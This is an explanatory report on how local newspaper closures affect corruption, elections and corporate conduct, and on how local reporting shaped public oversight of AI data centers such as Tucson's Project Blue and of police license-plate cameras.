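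The May 2026 working paper *When the Watchdog Leaves, the Empire Shrinks* (Cha, Chiou and Wu) studied newspaper closures from 2003 to 2018 and found that chief executives became more cautious after the local newspaper closed, making fewer and smaller acquisitions. Cha, Chiou and Wu argue that local newspapers mainly supply information to investors, and that executives with less coverage find it harder to raise money and worry more about their reputations.

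Both results could be right, because a takeover is public whether or not the local paper covers it, while the local paper may be the only outlet to cover a chemical leak at a plant. But Cha and colleagues' result counts against the idea that everyone behaves worse when a newspaper closes. It also fits the explanation that lenders charge local governments more because the lenders have less information.

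Matherly and Greenwood (2023) found that federal corruption charges rose after major American dailies closed, and that online outlets did not offset the increase. In Columbia Journalism Review, they report the same pattern in Brazil, which lost 65 dailies between 2011 and 2021. Charges are an imperfect measure of corruption because they also depend on how hard prosecutors look, but it seems unlikely that prosecutors in both countries started looking harder just as newspapers closed.

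### Fewer candidates for mayor

Most American papers have cut staff without closing, so Rubado and Jennings (2019) measured newsroom size in *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*. They matched 11 California dailies to 46 cities and 246 mayoral elections between 1994 and 2014. Where papers had cut more staff, fewer candidates ran, winners had larger margins, and more incumbents faced no opponent. Turnout also seemed to fall, but the evidence was weaker.

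Nieman Lab's *When local newspapers shrink, fewer people bother to run for mayor* (2019) gives the predicted effects of newsroom size on mayoral elections for a paper with a circulation of 10,000. With 18 people in the newsroom instead of three, the city would have about one more candidate for mayor, which can make an uncontested election contested. The winner's expected margin would be about 50 points with five journalists, 33 with 15 and 24 with 20.

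Dull politics could also cause staff cuts, by giving readers less reason to buy the paper. Rubado and Jennings guarded against this by comparing each year's staffing with the following year's elections. But something else could still have caused both. In a declining city, a paper might lose advertisers one year, and the people who would have run for mayor might move away the next. The sample is also smaller than 246 elections suggests, because only 11 newsrooms covered them. Unusual events at two or three of these papers could have affected dozens of the elections.

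### Split-ticket voting and turnout

*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) examined split-ticket voting, which means choosing candidates of different parties for different offices. It measured this as the gap between Barack Obama's share of a county's vote in 2012 and the Democratic Senate candidate's share. If Obama got 54% and the Senate candidate 60%, the gap was six points. In 66 counties that had lost a daily or weekly paper since 2009, the gap was 1.9 points smaller than in 77 similar counties.

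The researchers compared counties at a single election. They couldn't measure how voting had changed in most of the closure counties, which had no Senate race in 2008, so they matched counties in the same state on race, age, income, education, earlier partisanship and access to broadband. An important difference they didn't measure could still distort the result. They calculated that it would have to roughly double the odds of a closure to make the result statistically insignificant, which is possible but would be a large omission.

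Darr and colleagues also checked whether counties that lost newspapers had always been more partisan. If so, the 25 counties that lost a paper in 2013 or 2014 should already have had a smaller gap in 2012, but they didn't.

The size of the counties is another reason for caution. Those with closures had over 400,000 adults on average, so many probably still had other papers. Gao and Heese both found that closures had little effect where other papers remained, so it is surprising that losing one paper, often a weekly, moved votes by almost two points. Darr and colleagues argue that even a paper with little political news affects voters, because reading it takes up time they would otherwise spend on national news.

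The researchers found no sign that more people left the Senate race blank, and took this as limited evidence that voters were relying more on party labels. Newer research by Li and Wagner complicates the point about national news. According to *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed*, a 2026 Issaquah Reporter column on their work, people who lose a local paper don't reliably turn to national outlets for national news.

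A 2026 study in the *Journal of Regional Science* supports the findings on voting with a before-and-after comparison of American counties from 1990 to 2016. According to the Fullerton Observer's *The Hidden Costs of News Deserts* (2026), counties that became news deserts had lower turnout in presidential elections and more polarized politics. Property crime and victimless crime rose modestly, but violent crime did not detectably increase. The drop in presidential turnout is striking because national coverage of those elections is plentiful everywhere.

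### How much did the lost papers do?

Many local papers did little watchdog work before they closed. Gao and colleagues searched the archives of papers that later disappeared and found about 150 articles a year on local government budgets, compared with 750 that mentioned football. In *Newspaper Decline and the Effect on Local Government Coverage* (Jennings, 2019), journalists interviewed at the California papers described a shift from setting the local agenda to reacting to it.

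Local papers also have reasons to soften their coverage of powerful institutions. Heese and colleagues cite evidence that papers wrote too favorably about local companies that advertised, and that papers near the chemical company DuPont were reluctant to criticize it over an environmental scandal. Gao and colleagues thought governments had less influence over coverage than companies, because they rarely provide much of a paper's income. That may be true of dailies, but some weeklies depend on income from government legal notices.

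This objection doesn't undermine the results, since the studies measured what happened after real papers closed, including timid ones. Three articles a week on the budget may have been enough to make officials a little more careful. If papers had stopped covering the council before they closed, the studies would understate what residents lost, because much of the harm would have come earlier.

Nonprofit and other start-ups may fill part of the gap. Medill's *News deserts hit new high and 50 million have limited access* (2025) counted more than 300 new local outlets in five years, 80% of them digital-only. Murphy told Poynter that most digital outlets repackaged other people's reporting when he began his research, but good ones now do their own. Older findings that the internet didn't replace newspapers may no longer hold where such outlets exist. Most of these outlets are in cities, so they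 help rural counties less.

New outlets also need readers. Researchers offered free online newspaper subscriptions to more than 2,000 Pennsylvanians, and 44 signed up, according to PsyPost's *Free newspaper subscriptions were offered to thousands*. Peterson and McCrain report in *Local political news may not be enough to help outlets* that extra coverage of mayoral elections didn't increase people's use of local news. The old newspaper reached many of its readers through its football coverage, so a start-up that covers only the council may do excellent work for very few people.

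### The chance of getting caught

A simple formula from the economics of crime helps to explain why even a little-read newspaper might matter:

expected cost of misconduct = chance of exposure × penalty if exposed

Suppose an official could gain $40,000 by steering a contract to a relative, but would lose $400,000 in income and fines if exposed. With a reporter in town, the chance of exposure might be 15%, so the expected loss is $60,000, which is more than the gain. If the paper closes and the chance drops to 5%, the expected loss falls to $20,000, which is less than the gain. These numbers are invented and real officials don't calculate so neatly, but they do notice whether anyone is monitoring what they do.

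A reporter can deter corruption without publishing a word about it. Brooklyn Eagle's *When Newspapers Disappear* says that deterrence comes from the possibility of a story. This makes a newspaper's value hard to see in its archive.

A closure can also reduce the penalty. Heese said, in remarks that Talking Biz News reprinted, that a company can pay a regulator's fine without hurting its reputation if the local media don't make a fuss. Since fewer neighbors would hear about the case, the official in the example might now face a penalty of only $300,000, which would lower the expected cost to $15,000.

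### Can machine-written news replace what was lost?

The four main studies provide no direct evidence on this, because the closures and staff cuts they examined had all happened by 2015, years before a language model could write a passable news story. The formula still gives a way to think about it.

Rewriting another outlet's stories leaves the chance of exposure at 5%, because it only repeats what someone else has already exposed. It could increase the penalty by spreading the news to more people, but Nota's sites had almost no readers, so they couldn't deter officials. A popular rewriting site could even lower the chance of exposure by taking advertising from the last paper with a reporter.

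False stories weaken deterrence in another way. Officials have a reason to stay honest because of the difference in how honest and dishonest officials fare. False accusations reduce that difference by punishing innocent people, as when Surrey Speak accused a candidate of posting racist tweets he hadn't written. If residents stop believing local accusations because so many are false, guilty officials also have less to fear from true ones.

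Summaries of meetings that nobody attended are more promising. If they raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 8%, the expected cost in the example would rise from $20,000 to $32,000. That would stop an official who stood to gain $25,000, though not one who stood to gain $40,000. At about $25 a meeting, the summaries would be very good value. They might also reassure lenders, who need to know about the budget but have no interest in the rest of the town's news.

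The small newspaper in Bell, California, a city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, shut down in the late 1990s. By 2010, the city manager's salary had reached $787,637, up from $72,000 in 1993, and the police chief earned 50% more than the chief in Los Angeles. According to Rebuild Local News, officials approved all the raises at public meetings. If the documents for those meetings included the city manager's salary, a current language model reading them would very probably have flagged it.

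But the *Los Angeles Times* had to request the employment contracts to expose the arrangement, so the full figures may have been hard to find in the meeting records. A publisher could use software to request and compare every city manager's contract in the state. That would be original reporting, and it would make exposure much more likely than summaries alone would, though someone would still have to pursue the cities that refused.

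The case of Harvey, Illinois, would have been much harder for software to detect. The city, which had no local newspaper, borrowed money for a hotel project between 2008 and 2010 and diverted at least $1.7 million of it. Its comptroller received about $269,000 in undisclosed payments, which no council recording or budget would have listed. A reporter might have missed the payments too, but could have noticed how little work was being done on the hotel and asked a contractor why.

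Officials can also adapt to software more easily than to a reporter. If they know a program summarizes whatever they say on camera, they can settle awkward matters beforehand, but a reporter might still call and ask about them.

A study by David Cuillier, a former newspaper editor, found that governments in states with fewer newspapers were less open in answering requests for records, according to *Research shows that government transparency decreases without newspapers* (2025). This is a correlation, and the governments may have been secretive before newspapers declined. But if newspapers do make governments more open, software that relies on public records will have fewer of them to use in the places that need it most.

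Information can also be published without reaching people. A 2026 study by Munevar, Nakhmurina and Samuels, listed by Rebuild Local News, found that taking government notices out of newspapers reduces citizens' participation in decisions. These notices are dry, and software could easily rewrite them, but their value seems to have come partly from appearing in something people already read.

Researchers could test the effect of meeting summaries with the same method they used for newspaper closures, because newsletters like Civic Sunlight's start in different towns at different times. They could compare the change in the number of candidates for local office after a newsletter started with the change in similar towns without one. With about 50 subscribers per town, the effect would probably be too small to detect unless the readers included candidates or incumbents.

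## Local reporting and public oversight of AI

Local governments make many of the decisions about AI that affect people most directly. AI companies need data centers, and a county board usually has to rezone the land before anyone can build one, while the city may supply the water. Police departments buy cameras that read license plates, school districts buy AI tutors, and welfare offices buy software that picks out claims for investigation. State regulators handle some decisions, such as power contracts, but most come up at local meetings that few reporters still attend.

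Some people argue that democratic control of AI depends on local reporting. When a local body makes a decision, someone has to find out while there is still time to change it. Someone then has to check the facts, and residents have to act on them. State and national lawmakers can learn from the result. Data centers offer the most evidence on whether oversight works this way, because companies have proposed so many of them in the last two years.

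### Project Blue in Tucson

In June 2025, people in Tucson, Arizona, began hearing about a plan to build a data center on 290 acres of county land southeast of the city. Officials called it Project Blue and would not say which company would use it or how much water and electricity it would need. On June 17 the Pima County Board of Supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to a developer, Beale Infrastructure. The city council then had to decide whether to annex the site, which would have let Tucson supply it with water.

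On July 7, AZ Luminaria, a nonprofit news site, asked the county for emails and memos that mentioned Project Blue. Two weeks later it published a one-page county profile from 2023 containing the words "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services". Amazon Web Services is the part of Amazon that stores data and hosts websites for other organizations.

The *Arizona Daily Star*, Tucson's daily newspaper, had filed its own requests first, in June, but did not receive this page. When it asked again after Luminaria's story, the county refused, according to a *Star* article on This Is Tucson. A county spokesman said the memo had gone to Luminaria by mistake, so the discovery was partly luck.

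Luminaria's interviews also showed that the secrecy had kept basic facts from the officials voting on the sale as well as from residents. Mayor Regina Romero said she had not known who the company was. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who had voted for the sale, complained about a nondisclosure agreement he "never signed and didn't know about". Rex Scott, who chaired the board and stood by his vote for the sale, said all five supervisors wished they'd had more information.

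In October, AZ Luminaria (2025) obtained a nondisclosure agreement through another records request. The county's procurement director had signed it in 2023, promising to keep Amazon's name secret for five years or until the project was finished. If anyone requested the information, the county would give Amazon ten days' notice to ask a court to block the release. Beale replied that it had no agreement with Amazon and that no other company was behind Project Blue. Beale's statement is compatible with the documents, because the county's promise of secrecy did not commit Amazon to using the site.

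### What the disclosure changed

The council voted unanimously on August 6 to end negotiations, 16 days after Luminaria named Amazon. The reporting probably helped, but the council might well have rejected the plan anyway. Several members complained about the secrecy, according to AZ Luminaria (2025), but two, Kevin Dahl and Paul Cunningham, had already said they would vote no whichever company it was. Opponents objected mainly to the project's water and electricity use, and the city had released a 47-page agreement with those figures a week before the Amazon story.

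The name came out five weeks after the county supervisors made their decision, too late to affect it. Beale still had its deal to buy the land, so it could build without the city. In September it said it would go ahead with air cooling, which needs much less water.

In early December the Arizona Daily Star reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Amazon had left because it could not work with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. A business leader had warned the supervisors in July that the company would "walk" if its name got out. If the sources were right, Amazon left because of the cooling rather than because its name had become public.

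The Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, then voted 4–1 to approve a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the site (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). Commissioners in the majority argued that the data center would get electricity with or without the contract, and that only the contract protected other customers from its costs. Rachel Walden, who voted no, pointed out that the contract ran for ten years, while most contracts she had seen in other states ran for 14 to 17. The contract also didn't require the data center to cut its electricity use in an energy emergency, as AZ Luminaria (2025) reported from the nine-hour meeting.

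The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, contested the approval, saying it let the developers set rates in secret (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*). Requests for a rehearing then failed automatically because the commission did not act on them within 20 days (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026).

Without city water, Beale turned to wells. In January 2026 the state approved permits for Bobcat Tucson Water LLC to pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year at the site, or about 31 million gallons. Beale told the Arizona Daily Star that the data center would use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, about as much as two or three restaurants. That is at most 22 acre-feet a year, so the permits allow more than four times what Beale says the data center needs. Filling the cooling system once would take another three to nine acre-feet,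 which explains little of the gap.

Even so, this is far less water than the original plan required. Supervisor Jen Allen had estimated that plan's use at nearly 2 million gallons a day, about 100 times Beale's new estimate. The two figures may not be comparable if hers included later phases. The source is also different, because the wells use groundwater and the city had planned to supply treated wastewater in the long run.

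Construction has caused further disputes. In spring 2026 the city found that a contractor had obtained a city water meter and was trucking water to the site to control dust. The city took away the meter, and the county then cited the contractor for dust. Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that in July a recycling business stopped supplying the site with water after a public backlash. On December 4, Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the wells had been drilled and that Beale could complete the first phase by the end of 2028.

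Public scrutiny therefore changed how the data center will be cooled and where its water will come from, and may have driven away its first user, but it didn't stop construction.

### License plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates, and police departments can search one another's data. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers had run thousands of searches on behalf of federal agents or for reasons connected with immigration, although the federal immigration agency had no contract with Flock. The report drew on a search log that researchers had obtained through a records request to the police in Danville, a small city in Illinois. That August, the Chicago suburb of Evanston moved to end its contract with Flock after a state audit found that the company had let federal border agents search Illinois data.

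The cameras form a network, so one small department's log listed searches by officers all over the country. A national outlet could therefore find the pattern without a reporter in Danville. Land deals have no such log, so reporters have to uncover them one county at a time.

Even with the log, someone local has to ask the police chief what a search was for, because officers type in their own reasons and "investigation" could mean almost anything. Someone also has to notice when the contract comes up for renewal. Software for schools and welfare offices is probably even harder to follow, because it has no visible signs such as a construction site or cameras on poles. A school board may renew a subscription to an AI tutor without discussing it.

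### Finding out in time

Tucson's secrecy was typical. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data center company. News stories sometimes describe the 31 as projects or officials. Quartz (2026) reports that NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies.

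Nondisclosure agreements account for only part of the secrecy. In Wisconsin, reporters found them in four of seven major projects, but officials had kept the other three quiet too (WPR). In DeForest, near Madison, officials worked on a $12 billion proposal for months before announcing it, and a ban on the agreements wouldn't have affected that case.

Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), an NPR story, reports that every member of the board that negotiated a $3.6 billion data center in Boyce, Louisiana, signed a nondisclosure agreement. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents had heard rumors months earlier, but officials either didn't answer their questions or told them the details were confidential. Residents didn't get a town hall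 until June, when the company and the board said an environmental study had found negligible effects but that they would not release it.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says land prices can change when people learn that a particular company is looking at a site. The chief executive of Applied Digital, which is building the Boyce data center, says the company's plans can count as inside information because its shares trade publicly, and that secrecy agreements keep officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules.

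The argument about land prices is reasonable when a company is buying from several farmers. It is weaker in Tucson, where the seller was the county, so a higher price would have benefited the public. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, got a $10 billion data center without signing any nondisclosure agreements. They posted the appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract online. The company accepted those terms, though others might have refused them.

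Reporters can find out which officials have signed secrecy agreements, even if they can't force them to talk. Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, used records requests to find at least eight such agreements in Pennsylvania. Craig High, an official in Anthony Township, refused to sign and so never got his meeting with the company. Another official, Larry Padora, signed after his county's lawyer told both sides that the state's open records law made the agreement unenforceable. The only confidential information he learned was that Amazon would be the user.

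#### Do companies choose places without reporters?

*AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren’t* (Baker, 2026) reports that half of the data center projects are in communities with too few reporters to examine their costs and benefits. The study comes from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News.

The finding doesn't show that companies seek out places with little local news coverage. In Medill's 2025 count, about 55% of American counties had one local news source or none. The two studies measure different things, but if companies had picked counties at random, about half of the data center projects would probably have ended up in places with little coverage. Data centers need cheap land and a lot of power, and rural counties often have both.

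Some journalists think that companies deliberately look for news deserts because they face less scrutiny there. One of them, Haussamen, told the Columbia Journalism Review that this was "a fact" for at least some big companies. Haussamen was discussing a project near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where the company had apparently not expected the coverage it got. Haussamen covered the project, so the opinion is informed, but an internal email or a former employee's account would be much better evidence. Residents of news deserts get less reporting on such projects whether or not companies chose the location for that reason.

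### Checking the facts

There is less evidence about this step than about any other. Reporters have uncovered many agreements, but nobody seems to have measured how often they correct false claims about data centers, or whether residents know more about a data center proposed nearby if their community has a newspaper.

Individual cases suggest that checking developers' promises matters. These promises usually come as forecasts, such as the 180 jobs in the presentation to Pima County's supervisors, and can only be checked years later by somebody who remembers them. In Tucson, a reporter could ask for the wells' pumping records in 2029 and compare them with 20,000 gallons a day. Even finding out about a project is difficult. According to Mirror Indy, a news site in Indianapolis, projects first appear as land purchases, zoning changes and building permits in the names of shell companies, and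 the city's newsrooms are "scrambling to keep up".

### What voters did in November 2026

On November 3, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and ten other measures against data centers, and rejected 13 measures that supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centers.

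The total of 41 votes makes the results look more widespread than they were. Ohio held 21 of them, including four in the town of Wilmington about separate pieces of land. Nine votes were advisory. Campaigners also tend to get measures on the ballot where they already have strong support. Still, opposition extends beyond a few towns, since nearly three-quarters of Pennsylvanians said in a Quinnipiac poll that they would oppose a data center in their community.

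These votes are weak evidence of the value of local reporters. If nearly every town votes the same way, having a newspaper can't explain much of the difference between them. Reporters might affect whether a measure reaches the ballot, or whether voters choose a ban or a more precise rule. Perry, Ohio, for example, will require developers that want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. Voters need to know more about a deal to think of a rule like that than to vote for a ban.

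### From one county to the state capitol

In September 2025, Pima County's supervisors required staff to disclose a company's name before any public vote on its project. But the rules applied only to new agreements, and it took a second round of reporting to show residents what those rules did not cover. A year later, Ferguson (2026) reported in *Another secret data center* that older agreements were still in force, including one for an unannounced data center near the town of Sahuarita. The *Tucson Agenda*, a local newsletter, got county records on the project, which staff called Project Gravel, and found that staff had been evaluating it for months (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*).

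States have been slower. By August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against secrecy agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller (2026)). Pennsylvania's House voted 171–31 to limit a tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use secrecy agreements, and in August the governor banned the agreements at agencies he oversees. Part of a Florida bill did the opposite, allowing cities and counties to keep proposals secret for up to 12 months (WUSF (2026)). In North Dakota, an industry representative argued that a proposed law could "halt or unwind a project" over "a paperwork violation" (News From The States).

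Companies respond to bad publicity too. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, the first big technology company to do so, according to Bisnow.

The influence of local reporting is fairly easy to trace here, because the agreements were secret and lawmakers could hardly object to them until someone published them. It is much harder to connect these laws to control over AI itself. A zoning board can decide where the computers go and who pays for the power lines, but not what a model is trained to do or how safe it is. Tucson's vote was similarly limited to oversight of a building. A council that decides which federal agencies may search its license plate cameras has a say in how the technology is used, which comes closer to what most people mean by governing AI.

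### Can others do the work?

The Virginia study is good evidence that residents can uncover secrecy agreements themselves, because a professor and an undergraduate found them across the state by sending letters that any resident could have sent. *Residents fill information gaps as data centers come knocking* (Belleau, 2026) describes Änna Farrar, who runs a home daycare in Warren County, Missouri, and researches a data center while the children nap. Residents like her may know more about a project than a reporter with four stories to file that day.

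But residents usually start after they have heard about a project, and often because they oppose it. A group fighting a data center has little reason to publicize a 99% drop in the center's water use, just as supporters have little reason to publicize unfavorable facts. The City of Tucson hoped its information page, *Project Blue*, would replace "misinformation and speculation", but it couldn't name the company there.

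National outlets do well when they can compare many cases, as NBC did, but they also rely heavily on local work. The NPR story about Boyce came from the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations in the region, and newsrooms in five states worked together to investigate how developers buy rural land, according to Planetizen's *Data center developers are using lawsuits, cash offers to ‘overwhelm’ rural America* (2026). Trackers also use local reporting. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) compiled its list of measures from Ballotpedia, another tracker, county election offices and local reporting. Without the reporters, it would have lost some detail but still had the results from official election records.

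National researchers need information about negotiations as well as their results. The Federation of American Scientists, which advises on science policy, looked for contracts in which data center developers promise benefits to a community and found eight. Officials often negotiate in secret, so the federation asked how anyone can have an informed debate "when we don't know what's on the table" (Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*).

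#### AI on public records

Software could do some of this work faster than reporters. The state approved Bobcat Tucson Water's permits in January 2026, but the *Star* reported on the wells in May. A program that checked new well permits against the data center's parcel number could have alerted the paper the same week. Hearst's meeting monitor and the *Plain Dealer*'s transcript tool already do something similar for public meetings.

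A simple keyword alert can miss a project with a code name, because people can't search for "Project Blue" if they haven't heard of it. A current language model could search every county agenda in a state for large land sales to an unnamed buyer, and could read thousands of released emails overnight. A resident could use it as easily as a reporter. This may be the best reason to think that places without newspapers can keep watch on their own governments.

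In Tucson, the software would have found the June land sale and the wells. It couldn't have found the 2023 memo until the county released it, which the county says was unintentional. It also would have missed Amazon's departure, which a *Star* reporter learned about from three people who trusted the reporter enough to talk. An official can also ignore a program more easily than a person with a camera. In Minnesota, a county commissioner had signed a secrecy agreement, and a reporter for the *Duluth Monitor* confronted him about the lack of time for public comment. The commissioner repeatedly answered, with an expletive, that he didn't care what the reporter thought (Route Fifty (2025)). The exchange was on video, so voters could at least judge his answer.

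### When AI companies pay for the news

A news site that an AI company runs or pays for has an interest in how the public sees AI. Microsoft, which Nota named as a partner, builds data centers. Readers have reason to want to know about that connection, but it doesn't show that Nota slanted its coverage. Prism's story about the data center proposed in Gallup got the main facts right. A site could also favor the industry by leaving stories out, which is much harder to detect.

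The question will become more pressing if developers start to fund local papers. Steven Waldman, the president of Rebuild Local News, proposes this in *AI Data Centers Should Help Finance Independent Local Journalism* (2026). He thinks communities should be free to refuse data centers, but that those negotiating with a developer should ask for money for independent journalism as well as help with electricity and water.

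The money could pay for the checking that is missing, and one reporter's salary would be a tiny expense on a $3.6 billion project. But a paper that expects the money has a reason to hope the council approves the data center, and one that gets a check every year has a reason not to upset the company. A single payment, made before construction to a local foundation that chooses which newsroom to fund, would remove most of the pressure to please the company. The paper would still have a reason to hope for approval, so it would have to tell its readers about the money while the council was still deciding.
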